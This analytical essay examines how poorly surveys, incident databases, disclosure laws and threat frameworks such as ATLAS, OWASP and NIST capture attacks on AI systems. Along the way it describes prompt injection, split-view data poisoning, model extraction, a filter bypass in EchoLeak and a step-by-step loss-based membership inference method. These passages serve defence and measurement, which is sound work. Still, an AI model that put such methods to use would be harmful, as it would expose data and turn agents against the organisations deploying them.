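A survey with a poor definition can still detect change if similar samples answer the same question each year, because the errors may stay roughly constant. Gartner's deepfake questions are the best example here. In its *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025), 43% of 302 security leaders reported an incident on an audio call and 37% on a video call. A year later, the figures were 41% and 36% among 297 leaders, according to IT-Online's *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* (2026).

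With samples this small, a difference of less than about eight points could easily be chance, so the figures are compatible with a modest rise or fall. They don't support the surge that the articles' titles suggest. Neither IT-Online nor Help Net Security's *The latest deepfake numbers give CISOs plenty to worry about* (2026) gives a 2026 figure for attacks through prompts, which would have been much more useful for judging a taxonomy of attacks on AI.

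IBM's figure for breaches of AI models or applications rose from 13% in IBM (2025) to over 20% in 2026. If the two samples were of similar size, the rise is too large to be due to chance. But more companies now have AI systems to breach. If the share of IBM's respondents with such systems had grown from 50% to 77%, for example, the rate among companies with AI would have stayed at 26%. The rise is decent evidence that breached companies now report more trouble involving AI, but not that any given AI system has become more likely to be attacked.

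HiddenLayer's comparisons are less reliable because the earlier figures change between editions. HiddenLayer (2024) reported that 77% of companies had identified a breach. The next edition reported 74% and called it an increase from 67%. The 67% may leave out companies that only suspected a breach, but the announcement doesn't explain the change.

The figures on shadow AI, the use of AI tools without a company's approval, have a similar problem. The 2026 announcement says that the share of organizations calling it a problem rose from 61% in 2025 to 76%, "one of the largest shifts in the dataset". But the 61% matches the figure in the first edition, from 2024, and the second edition reported 72%. A rise from 72% to 76% could be due to chance. The questions may also have differed, which would make the comparison even less reliable.

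One in eight reported AI breaches involved agents, according to the 2026 announcement. It gives no overall breach rate, but 31% of the 250 organizations didn't know whether they had suffered a breach, so at most 69%, or about 172, can have reported one. If each of those reported one breach, at most 22 organizations had a breach involving agents.

### What a sound survey would need

A better survey would replace "AI breach" with a description of an event, such as "someone outside your company got your AI system to reveal information or take an action that it shouldn't have". It would first ask whether the company runs a system that the attack could affect, then ask separately about attempts, compromises and losses.

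The researchers would also need to select companies from a list that covers the whole population, such as a business register, and report how many refused to take part. Publishing the wording and the number of answers behind each percentage takes almost no effort. BCG, a consulting firm, did both on a slide from its March 2026 survey of 302 security leaders. One question had only 70 answers, which gives a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points.

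Follow-up interviews would be the most valuable addition. In the invented example, a survey of 1,000 companies gets 118 yes answers, 20 of them true. A small team could interview all 118 in a few weeks, ask for logs or an incident report, and discard reports of deepfake calls and stolen passwords. It should also interview some of the companies that said no, to estimate how many attacks people had missed or forgotten.

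Such a survey would have to be larger than the ones discussed here. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of 300 would contain about six attacked companies, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%, even if every answer were correct. Six cases split among ten OWASP categories would give a company almost no basis for deciding which risks to defend against first.

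## Why attacks on AI systems go undetected and unreported

Follow-up interviews can remove false reports from a survey, but they can't add attacks that nobody at the company noticed. Incident databases miss these attacks too. They probably miss many attacks on models, which often leave traces that only one company can see and that could have an innocent cause. A lack of recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence that a type of attack is rare, unless it causes a loss that the victim would almost certainly notice.

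### How an attack drops out of the record

An attack normally reaches the public record only if all of these things happen:

1. The system keeps a log that contains signs of the attack.
2. The signs trigger an alert, or someone happens to look.
3. The investigators recognise that the attacker went through the model.
4. The company tells someone outside, because it has to or because it chooses to.
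5. Whoever receives the report publishes it.

Suppose the shares of attacks that pass each step are 50%, 20%, 50%, 40% and 50% (invented figures). The public then learns of one attack in a hundred (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01), although no single step removes more than four in five. Some attacks skip steps, for example when the attacker boasts or a researcher finds the stolen data.

Even a fairly ordinary intrusion can go unnoticed for a long time. In the ShadowRay campaign, attackers broke into servers running Ray, a tool for spreading AI workloads over many machines, without needing to fool a model. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ray accepted jobs without checking that the sender had permission. Security scans left the problem out because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or a feature, and the attackers had seven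 months to steal data and mine cryptocurrency.

Attacks on the model itself are harder to recognise:

| Attack | Trace | Who may hold it | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model extraction | Many similar queries, from one account or a coordinated group | The model's provider | A heavy customer |
| Data poisoning | Altered training data, and odd behaviour on certain inputs | Whoever kept a copy of the data | A labelling mistake or an ordinary model error |
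| Prompt injection | The attacker's text in the model's input, and any actions the model then took | The provider or the company running the application, if it stores prompts | The model made a mistake, or the user asked for the action |

Providers usually have logs of extraction attacks because they have to bill for queries. Anthropic noticed the distillation campaigns against Claude partly because of their very high volume, and a smaller attack would be much harder to spot. Colter and colleagues mention researchers who recovered more than 10,000 examples of ChatGPT's training data for $200 in query costs. Those researchers extracted data rather than the model, but a $200 bill doesn't stand out from other customers' bills. The attacker also takes only a copy, so the provider has no missing data or model to notice.

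Data poisoning can happen on a website the developer doesn't control, long before anyone notices its effects. Liaghati and Baker (2024), presenting MITRE's work on AI security, list a case study of "split-view" poisoning, in which an attacker changes the content at a web address listed in a dataset after the dataset's makers have checked it. If the developer doesn't keep a copy of the content it trained on, the evidence may be gone. The model's behaviour is a poor substitute for that evidence because, as Carnegie Mellon University (2026) told a NIST workshop, it is hard to work out the causes of an AI incident from what an observer can see.

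A company that stores only its model's answers has no record of the instructions planted in a prompt injection attack. Even if it stores everything, it may see nothing wrong, because a manipulated agent uses its own valid permissions. Anthropic and Microsoft both think US federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's (2026) summary of comments that companies sent to NIST.

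### Who would notice

Logs help a security team detect an attack only if the team knows what to look for. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) points out that detecting some attacks on AI takes machine learning expertise, which many security teams lack. It adds that companies may also lack the incentive to identify and disclose the attacks.

Three years later, organisations were still deploying AI faster than they updated their response plans, according to Robert Saul, who runs Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers. His summary appears in the programme for NIST's May workshop (NIST, 2026). At the same workshop, NIST's *AI Incident Management* listed new response practices for attacks on AI as work NIST planned to start.

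Better logging would help companies detect attacks. MITRE recommends that companies log access to their models, including queries. But storing every prompt costs money and creates a privacy risk, and nobody can read them all. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, say it is still unknown how to monitor AI systems to catch the most attacks with limited resources. Some attacks are also spread over many steps or inputs, each of which may look harmless.

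### MITRE's AI Incident Sharing

MITRE set up AI Incident Sharing to deal with the fourth step, in which a company that knows about an attack has to tell someone. The website went live in September 2024, and MITRE (2024) announced it on 2 October. Anyone can submit an incident, whether an attack or an accident.

MITRE's incident form asks about the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident. It builds on STIX, a standard format that security teams already use to share information about threats. MITRE's Christina Liaghati said in IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024) that MITRE kept the number of required fields low to make reporting easier. This is sensible, but each optional field a company leaves blank makes the report less useful as evidence.

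MITRE receives the reports under a data-sharing agreement and keeps them in a protected database. It shares anonymised versions with a group of trusted organisations, but the public sees neither these nor the originals. IT Brew says companies get membership of the group in exchange for a report, but MITRE promises only to consider them for membership.

Liaghati says that MITRE "sanitizes" and anonymises what it shares so that companies needn't fear for their reputations. The launch documents don't specify which details it removes. Removing the victim's name may not be enough, because an unusual system can identify its owner. If only one bank in a country opens accounts by face recognition, a report of an attack on "a bank's face recognition system" there would identify that bank. But if MITRE also removes the country and the type of system, other banks may not realise that the warning applies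 to them.

MITRE's public documents don't show how many incidents it has received. At the launch, Liaghati and Baker were still looking for beta testers and showed a "notional" design for a trends dashboard. They also invited companies to submit successful red-team exercises. The plan for the following year was to "expedite" incident sharing (Sundar, 2025, *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*). Cunningham and Dotter's May 2026 progress report counts new techniques, mitigations and case studies, but not incidents received.

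Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the scheme has received five reports or a thousand. MITRE could publish a yearly total, split into attacks, accidents and exercises, which would be unlikely to identify anyone. The scheme may be useful to its members, but until MITRE publishes such figures, outsiders can't use it as evidence for or against any category in ATLAS.

### Why companies keep quiet

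Anonymity protects a company's reputation, but it may not protect the company in court. Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that a company that writes down how its AI caused harm may be producing evidence for people who sue it. The most honest and detailed account is also the most useful to an opposing lawyer. A company that sends an anonymised copy to MITRE still has the original in its files.

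*AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists other legal obstacles, including competition law and contracts. For example, a supplier may have promised its customers not to discuss their systems. Competitors also have less reason to help each other. *FLARE-AI* (2026) finds little evidence that AI developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with rivals, even when those rivals' models could have the same weakness.

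McGregor thinks that security incidents should be easier to share than accidents, because companies are used to working together against attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives this some support. It describes a channel through which developers of advanced AI exchange information on threats and weaknesses such as jailbreaks and data poisoning. But the Forum keeps this channel separate from mandatory reporting and warns against sharing schemes that unintentionally trigger reporting duties. Companies may therefore share more with each other without adding to the public record.

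### The AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors review the submissions. The database had 6,173 reports in May 2026, the figure McGregor (2026) uses in the title *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. Several reports can describe the same incident. Bieringer and colleagues count just over 1,500 incident entries as of July 2026, or about four reports per entry.

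Attacks on AI are only part of the database. McGregor divides incidents into accidents, misuse, and security incidents, in which an AI system is the target. He counts misuse of a hosted model as a security incident if the model was supposed to refuse the request, which is a reasonable way to handle jailbreaks.

The bigger limitation is that most of the information comes from the press. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that this favours newsworthy events, while a company may quietly fix a technical flaw or never detect the attacker. Journalists are more likely to cover a deepfake of a politician than a few thousand odd queries to a fraud detector. Letting anyone submit reports to the database hasn't solved this, because few people do, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

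Other collections have similar sources. Of the nine that Bieringer and colleagues compare, six use media reports, and only one, the 32 incidents collected by Grosse and her colleagues, uses anonymous reports. Grosse's earlier questionnaire study, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, found evasion and poisoning incidents that the media hadn't covered, but concluded that they were less common than ordinary security incidents.

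### What the law requires

Reporting laws could fill part of the gap, but whether the current ones require a report depends mostly on how much harm an incident does. The table compares these laws with the two voluntary schemes.

| Scheme | What gets reported | Who can read it | Attacks on models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Sharing | Whatever a company chooses to submit | MITRE; trusted members see anonymised versions | Covered |
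| AI Incident Database | Harms that someone submits and editors accept | Anyone | Covered if somebody makes them public |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Authorities | Covered if they lead to a serious incident |
| California's SB 53 | The most serious or safety-critical cases | Authorities | Probably few |
| US securities filings | Risks that matter to investors | Anyone | Covered if they matter financially |

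The EU AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported, under separate rules for high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring, and for the most capable general-purpose models. A poisoned medical model that injured patients should qualify if someone traced the injuries to the model, but a prompt injection that made an assistant leak one customer's emails might not. McGregor adds that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such reports at scale doesn't exist yet.

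H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the United States in June 2026, would define terms such as "security incident" and "vulnerability" and create a path to federal reporting. McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents because they already have institutions for handling security data. I think he is right, and a reporting duty based on the type of attack would also cover attacks that did little harm.

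Companies volunteer little about AI incidents in their securities filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents of all kinds with the filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%). These omissions don't necessarily break the law, since an incident can harm someone without mattering to investors in a company as large as Alphabet. Filings also tend to describe risks as possibilities. Meta's annual report of January 2026, for example, mentions prompt injection as something that could happen, so readers can't tell from it whether it has.

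### How little an empty record proves

Suppose that attacks hit each system at an average rate of r per year, independently of each other, and that we watch for n deployment-years. (One system in use for one year is one deployment-year.) The chance of seeing no attacks at all is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so if we see nothing, the 95% upper bound on the rate is:

r ≤ 3 / n

With 1,000 deployment-years and no attacks, the bound is 0.003 a year, or one attack per system every 333 years. That would be reassuring, but the formula assumes that we would have recorded every attack. If the record catches only a share d of them, the recorded attacks happen at a rate of r × d, and the bound becomes:

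r ≤ 3 / (n × d)

| Share of attacks recorded (d) | Highest rate not ruled out, for 1,000 deployment-years |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.003 a year |
| 10% | 0.03 a year |
| 1% | 0.3 a year |
| 0.1% | 3 a year |

At d = 1%, the empty record is compatible with as many as 0.3 attacks per system per year. At that rate, there would be 300 attacks across the 1,000 deployment-years, and a given company would have about a one-in-four chance of suffering at least one in a year. Because this rate is an upper bound, the record is just as compatible with no attacks at all.

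Collecting more data of the same kind would improve this only slowly. To get back to 0.003 with d = 1%, we would need 100,000 deployment-years. For public databases, n is usually unknown too.

### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

There is a way to estimate how many incidents are missing, if two lists cover the same kind of incident over the same period. Biologists use it to count fish. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear on both. The first list has caught 12 of the second list's 40, or 30%. If it has also caught 30% of all incidents, the total is:

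60 / 0.3 = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so about 112 of the estimated 200 are missing from both. This estimate is rough because chance could easily have produced an overlap of 9, which would give a total of 267, or 15, which would give 160.

The method works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Lists drawn from the same news reports badly violate this condition. If shared articles raise the overlap from 12 to 30, the estimate falls to 60 × 40 / 30 = 80, implying that only 10 incidents are missing from both lists. Attacks that never made the news couldn't appear on either list, so the lists provide almost no information about them.

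The public AI databases are not independent of each other. Allmendinger and colleagues could match records in three of them partly because the records linked to the same articles. The tracker described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* is built on the AI Incident Database, so comparing those two would suggest that almost no incidents are missing, even if many were.

MITRE's confidential reports would make a much better second list because they come from companies rather than journalists. Only MITRE could compare the lists properly, since matching incidents requires the details it removes from the reports. If anonymity hid half of the 12 matches in the example, the estimate would double to 400. Even then, an attack that its victim never noticed would probably be missing from both lists.

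### Would large losses give attackers away?

A sceptic can reply that a profitable attack can't stay hidden forever. If criminals were making millions by attacking models, their victims' losses would eventually draw the attention of auditors, insurers or the police. The face recognition fraud against the Shanghai tax authority became public, as did ShadowRay, which cost victims almost $1 billion according to Colter and colleagues and over $1 billion according to Liaghati and Baker. Attacks may be rare because attackers prefer cheaper methods or have had few opportunities. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) found that companies gave outsiders little access to their models, though that was before agents began reading outsiders' emails and web pages.

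The argument is good for attacks that take money or computing power. If agents were regularly paying fraudulent websites thousands of dollars, their owners would see the payments on a bank statement, even without a useful log. A thief who runs models on a stolen account leaves the victim with a bill. However, victims who notice a loss don't always learn its cause. A bank may write off a fraudulent loan without learning that the applicant had fooled its scoring model, so the attack on the model isn't counted.

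An attack can go undetected if it causes no visible loss, especially if it only copies information. If a rival extracts a company's model, the company still has the model and may never know why the rival improved so quickly. Someone who uses prompt injection to read a company's emails may want to keep reading them, and so has reason to avoid causing visible damage. A poisoned model may behave normally until the attacker uses the trigger.

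In the formula, d is high for large thefts of money. If half of them came to light, 1,000 deployment-years without a known case would limit the rate to 0.006 a year. For espionage through an assistant, d could easily be 1% or less, and the same lack of known cases would allow a rate fifty times as high.

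## Listing a threat before anyone has used it

A lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that an attack is rare, so a framework that includes only recorded attacks will miss some real threats. But a framework that lists every attack an expert can imagine gives companies little help in choosing what to defend against first. Listing a threat early does little harm in a large catalogue that labels its evidence, but it needs a much stronger argument in a list of ten, where a speculative entry takes the place of another one.

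### How a threat gets in

All the main frameworks can list a threat without proof that an attacker has used it, but they differ in how easily a reader can tell which threats lack that proof.

| Scheme | Main basis for listing | How a reader can spot a threat with no known use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATT&CK | Public reports of what adversaries did | The technique's page has no examples of adversaries using it |
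| ATLAS | Research, demonstrations or real incidents | The label is "feasible" or "demonstrated" |
| OWASP's LLM list | Practitioners' votes, adjusted with incident data | The rank doesn't show it |
| OWASP's web application list | Data on tested applications, plus a community survey | The survey entries are the likeliest candidates |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Research literature, experts and the authors' own research | The text describes real cases for some types of attack |

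ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional hacking methods, has the strictest rule. In its 2020 design paper for ATT&CK, MITRE says that the catalogue draws largely on public reports of incidents. It distinguishes four grades of evidence:

- Reported: public sources describe real use.
- Reported, non-public: private sources describe real use, and public sources show that the technique exists.
- Underreported: adversaries are probably using the technique, but reports are missing, for example because the source is too sensitive.
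- Unreported: no source, public or private, says that anyone is using it.

MITRE can accept a technique at any of these grades. For an unreported technique, it considers how useful it would be and how likely adversaries are to adopt it. It accepts published red-team research partly because adversaries have copied such research before. ATT&CK is therefore mostly, but not entirely, a record of what attackers have done.

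MITRE also meant the design paper to guide similar catalogues for other technologies. ATLAS departs from that paper by showing the grade of evidence, so readers can filter out techniques that MITRE labels "feasible".

OWASP's LLM list gives expert judgement the largest role. Lambros and Wilson argue that if the list exists to warn people, expert opinion should outweigh incident counts for new threats. OWASP's older list of web application flaws relies more on data. In its 2021 edition, two of the ten categories came from a community survey and eight from data on flaws that testers found in applications, rather than on attacks.

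### What NIST's literature review can support

NIST said it based the 2023 edition of its taxonomy on a survey of the research literature. That literature is still the main visible source for the 2025 edition. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 references on attacks against machine learning posted to one research archive between 2021 and July 2024.

They also describe some attacks by real adversaries. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for US state agencies. People used masks, deepfakes and pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

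These cases support NIST's category of evasion, but they hardly resemble the methods that fill most of its evasion chapter, such as gradient calculations and searches that need hundreds of queries. Reviewing the literature seems to have produced the right category here but a poor picture of how criminals use it.

Attackers have also used training-data poisoning. Besides the corruption of Tay, Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter, and someone who submitted altered ransomware samples so that the scanning service VirusTotal would misclassify that family of ransomware. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders supplied. These cases don't show that anyone has poisoned a large language model.

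The number of papers on an attack is no substitute for such cases. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks in 932 papers on language models. About three-quarters of the categories in its taxonomy concern getting past a model's safety training, and only 5% concern disrupting a service. The split may only reflect what researchers find interesting or easy to test. One well-known attack also appeared under 29 names, so a careless count could treat it as many separate threats.

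### The case for listing early

The argument for early listing has three premises:

1. Defences take time to build.
2. Public records trail attacks.
3. A warning list that waits for victims fails its purpose.

The first premise has good support. Two research groups found an effective way to fool neural networks in 2013, and Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that designing a model that resists such attacks without losing accuracy was still an open problem. In the meantime, researchers broke 10 proposed detection methods in one study and 13 defences in another. But this history also weakens the case for early listing, because a warning may lead companies to buy a bad defence if no good one exists.

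The second premise is also sound. MITRE says the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, and frameworks often take months to list those that do.

The third premise is too strong. Suppose an attack would hit 100 companies over three years, and a framework lists it after the fifth is hit. The warning comes too late for those five but can still help the other 95. Waiting does more damage when an attack hits many victims at once, or when the harm can't be undone.

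The US Census Bureau can't take back statistics once people have copied them. It studied whether an attacker could reconstruct individuals' answers from published totals. According to Vassilev and colleagues, that study motivated its use of differential privacy for the 2020 census. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. The noise makes the statistics less accurate, but waiting for an attack could have exposed people's answers permanently.

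The argument also requires that experts can predict which new threats will arrive, a fourth premise that its supporters seldom state. If they can't, early listing mostly produces false alarms. Lambros and Wilson don't test this premise, because they compare the experts' current ranking with past incidents. OWASP could test it by recording the experts' forecasts for each new threat now and checking them in three years.

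### The case against

Security teams can't address every entry in a framework. MITRE warns that ATT&CK isn't a checklist and that covering every technique is unrealistic, even though adversaries have used most of them. Its Center for Threat-Informed Defense also says that defenders can't prepare for every scenario.

Speculative entries make this problem worse. Of the 507 categories in Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, 106 describe attacks that none of their 932 papers mentioned. The researchers added these from the wider literature or by working out what an attacker could do. A team that spent one working day on each of these categories would need about five months.

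But some of those days might be well spent. One of the 106 categories is an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation, and Proofpoint has since reported that criminals sell tools that write such invitations. The tools don't prove that anyone has carried out this attack, but they make it seem much more plausible. A category with no observed attacks can also show researchers what they haven't tested. Iyer and colleagues' scheme has 24 combinations of target and technique, and they found that three leading benchmarks together covered at most six.

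A more troubling objection is that a threat's place on the list can become evidence for keeping it there. OWASP lists a threat because experts expect it, vendors cite OWASP when they sell protection, and experts then hear about the threat more often and vote for it again. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge part of this loop, saying that last year's list and recent reading may influence voters.

Incident data won't necessarily provide an independent check on a taxonomy. The classifier behind the OWASP incident ranking had to put every record into one of the list's existing categories, so records that fit none of them well could inflate a category's count. Lambros and Wilson concede that they are partly measuring the classifier's tendency to favor certain categories.

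### A rule for deciding

The two sides can be put into one rule. A framework should list a threat when:

p × L × r > C

Here p is the chance that the attack hits a typical reader's company, L is the loss if it does, r is the share of that loss the listing would avert, and C is the cost of the attention the entry takes. All four should cover the same period.

Take an invented threat with a 2% chance of causing a $5 million loss, where listing it would avert 30% of the loss:

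0.02 × $5,000,000 × 0.30 = $30,000

The entry is worth including if it costs the average reader less than $30,000 in staff time and other spending. If the cost is $10,000, the listing breaks even when p is about 0.67%, since 10,000 / (5,000,000 × 0.30) ≈ 0.0067. The editors then only need to judge whether p is above or below 0.67%, although for a new attack even that may be a guess.

r is easy to overestimate because it includes only the share of losses that the listing itself prevents. If half of readers act on the entry and their defences stop 60% of the loss, r is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, but it is much lower if most of those readers would have built the defence anyway.

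In a list of ten, adding a threat also means losing the value of the entry it replaces. Suppose the replaced threat has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million loss, and listing it averts 40% of that loss. Listing it is then worth 0.10 × $1,000,000 × 0.40 = $40,000. Replacing it with the threat whose listing is worth $30,000 would leave the average reader $10,000 worse off, even if both entries take the same attention.

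A common threat doesn't always belong on the list, though. If companies already know about the displaced threat and would defend against it without the list, its r might be only 10%. Its value would then be $10,000, and the new threat should replace it. This is probably the best argument for putting unfamiliar threats on a short list.

Adding a technique to ATLAS doesn't displace another, so listing one before anyone has used it does less harm there, but every extra entry still makes the catalogue slower to read.

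### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the best example of a successful early warning. Lambros and Wilson cite research on it from 2022 and 2023, before many companies had agents that could browse the web and spend money. OWASP put prompt injection on its first LLM list in 2023, when the risks were purely theoretical, according to Wilson, the project's founder. By October 2025, public web pages contained thousands of planted instructions, and by July 2026 Zscaler had found websites designed to make agents pay.

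The decision rule helps explain why early listing was reasonable. L was often small in 2023, because a manipulated chatbot can do little damage if it has no tools. L rose once companies connected models to mailboxes and payment systems. Defences take time to build and have to protect the systems in use when they are ready, so an editor who considered only the losses possible in 2023 would have undervalued the warning.

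It is harder to show that listing prompt injection early helped than that it anticipated later attacks. Microsoft already had a prompt injection filter in Copilot when researchers found EchoLeak in January 2025, so at least one large company had prepared before the known payment scams. But EchoLeak got past the filter, and no one knows how much OWASP's list influenced Microsoft's decision to build it. The payment scams also still have no documented victim, so the losses averted so far could be small.

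Prompt injection is also an example chosen with hindsight. A fair test of early listing has to include threats that experts described long ago but attackers seem to have ignored.

### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This could do harm if, for example, the model was trained on the records of patients with a rare disease, since finding a person's record among them would reveal their diagnosis. NIST lists the attack for both predictive and generative AI.

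One of the simplest methods uses the model's loss, a measure of how far its prediction is from the right answer:

1. The attacker gets hold of a record, such as a patient's test results, and its correct label.
2. The attacker sends the record to the model and calculates the loss from the answer.
3. If the loss is below a threshold, such as the average for training records, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data.

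This can work because training reduces a model's loss on its training records. Other methods train extra models, sometimes thousands, to learn how a model's behavior differs between records it was trained on and records it wasn't.

There is little sign that criminals use any of these methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe real-world cases of evasion and poisoning but have no such section for privacy attacks, and their review ends in March 2025. Among the 2026 records discussed earlier, none of the 28 cases in Google's February and May threat reports was membership inference, and neither was any of the eleven AI-related flaws in CISA's catalogue. IBM's doubtful cost figure is for model inversion, a different privacy attack.

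Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, but criminals also have good reasons not to try them. The attacker must already have the person's record and learns only one more fact about them, which may be wrong.

Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data. If the method finds half of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it produces 50 correct matches and 999 false ones. Fewer than one in 20 of the people it flags were in the data, so a blackmailer could identify patients more reliably by stealing the hospital's patient list.

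NIST is still right to include the attack. Developers can use it to test how much their own models reveal, and public tools such as TensorFlow Privacy make this fairly easy. A hospital that plans to release a model should run this test even if no criminal has ever tried the attack. Differential privacy also limits what the attack can reveal, though it usually makes the model less accurate.

Including the threat in OWASP's top ten would be much harder to justify, because many companies that use the list build applications on someone else's model and have no sensitive training data of their own. For them, p × L is close to zero, and the entry would displace a more useful one.

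### Labels, watch lists, blends and removal rules

MITRE's evidence labels are the easiest remedy. Readers can see that a "feasible" entry rests only on research, so they are less likely to treat the entry itself as evidence of the threat. The labels fail when someone quotes an entry without its label, or when MITRE doesn't update a label after new cases appear. Adding the date of the latest known use would help readers judge old "realized" labels. Labels also don't prevent an unobserved threat from displacing an observed one in a short list.

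A watch list deals with displacement directly. OWASP already tracks candidates that it keeps off the LLM list, such as persistent memory poisoning. It could publish them beside the main list each year, with the evidence needed to move each one onto that list. Companies may ignore anything outside the top ten, but a company with an unusual system could check the watch list for threats that affect it, and OWASP would have a public record of its forecasts.

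Weighted blends of expert judgment and data, such as the one behind OWASP's 2026 LLM list, are less useful for new threats than they may seem. Data can't correct the experts' speculation about a threat the data don't cover.

An advantage of reserving places, as the web application list does, is that the survey can displace only a limited number of entries backed by data. I would prefer the same method for the LLM list, but only once OWASP has better incident data. Adopting it now could reserve eight places for whatever the vulnerability databases happen to record.

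Rules for removing entries are the least developed remedy. Under its 2020 paper, MITRE can retire an ATT&CK entry that is no longer useful, for example after merging it with another. Retired entries disappear from the main website but stay in the data files, so older references still work. The paper sets no deadline for observing a technique added without evidence of use.

A required review would be better than an automatic deadline, which would remove the attacks that are hardest to detect. After three years without a known case, for example, the editors could ask whether anyone would have noticed the attack, whether the defence is still worthwhile, and whether the original argument still holds. A threat that fails the review could move from a top ten to a watch list, or stay in a large catalogue with a note that nobody has reported its use.

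Such reviews would be easier with data like the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's Sightings Ecosystem, which collects anonymous reports of when and where defenders detected ATT&CK techniques. An equivalent for ATLAS would help its editors estimate p for attacks that leave a recognisable trace. It would probably contain no reports of attacks that look like normal queries, whether or not anyone was using them.
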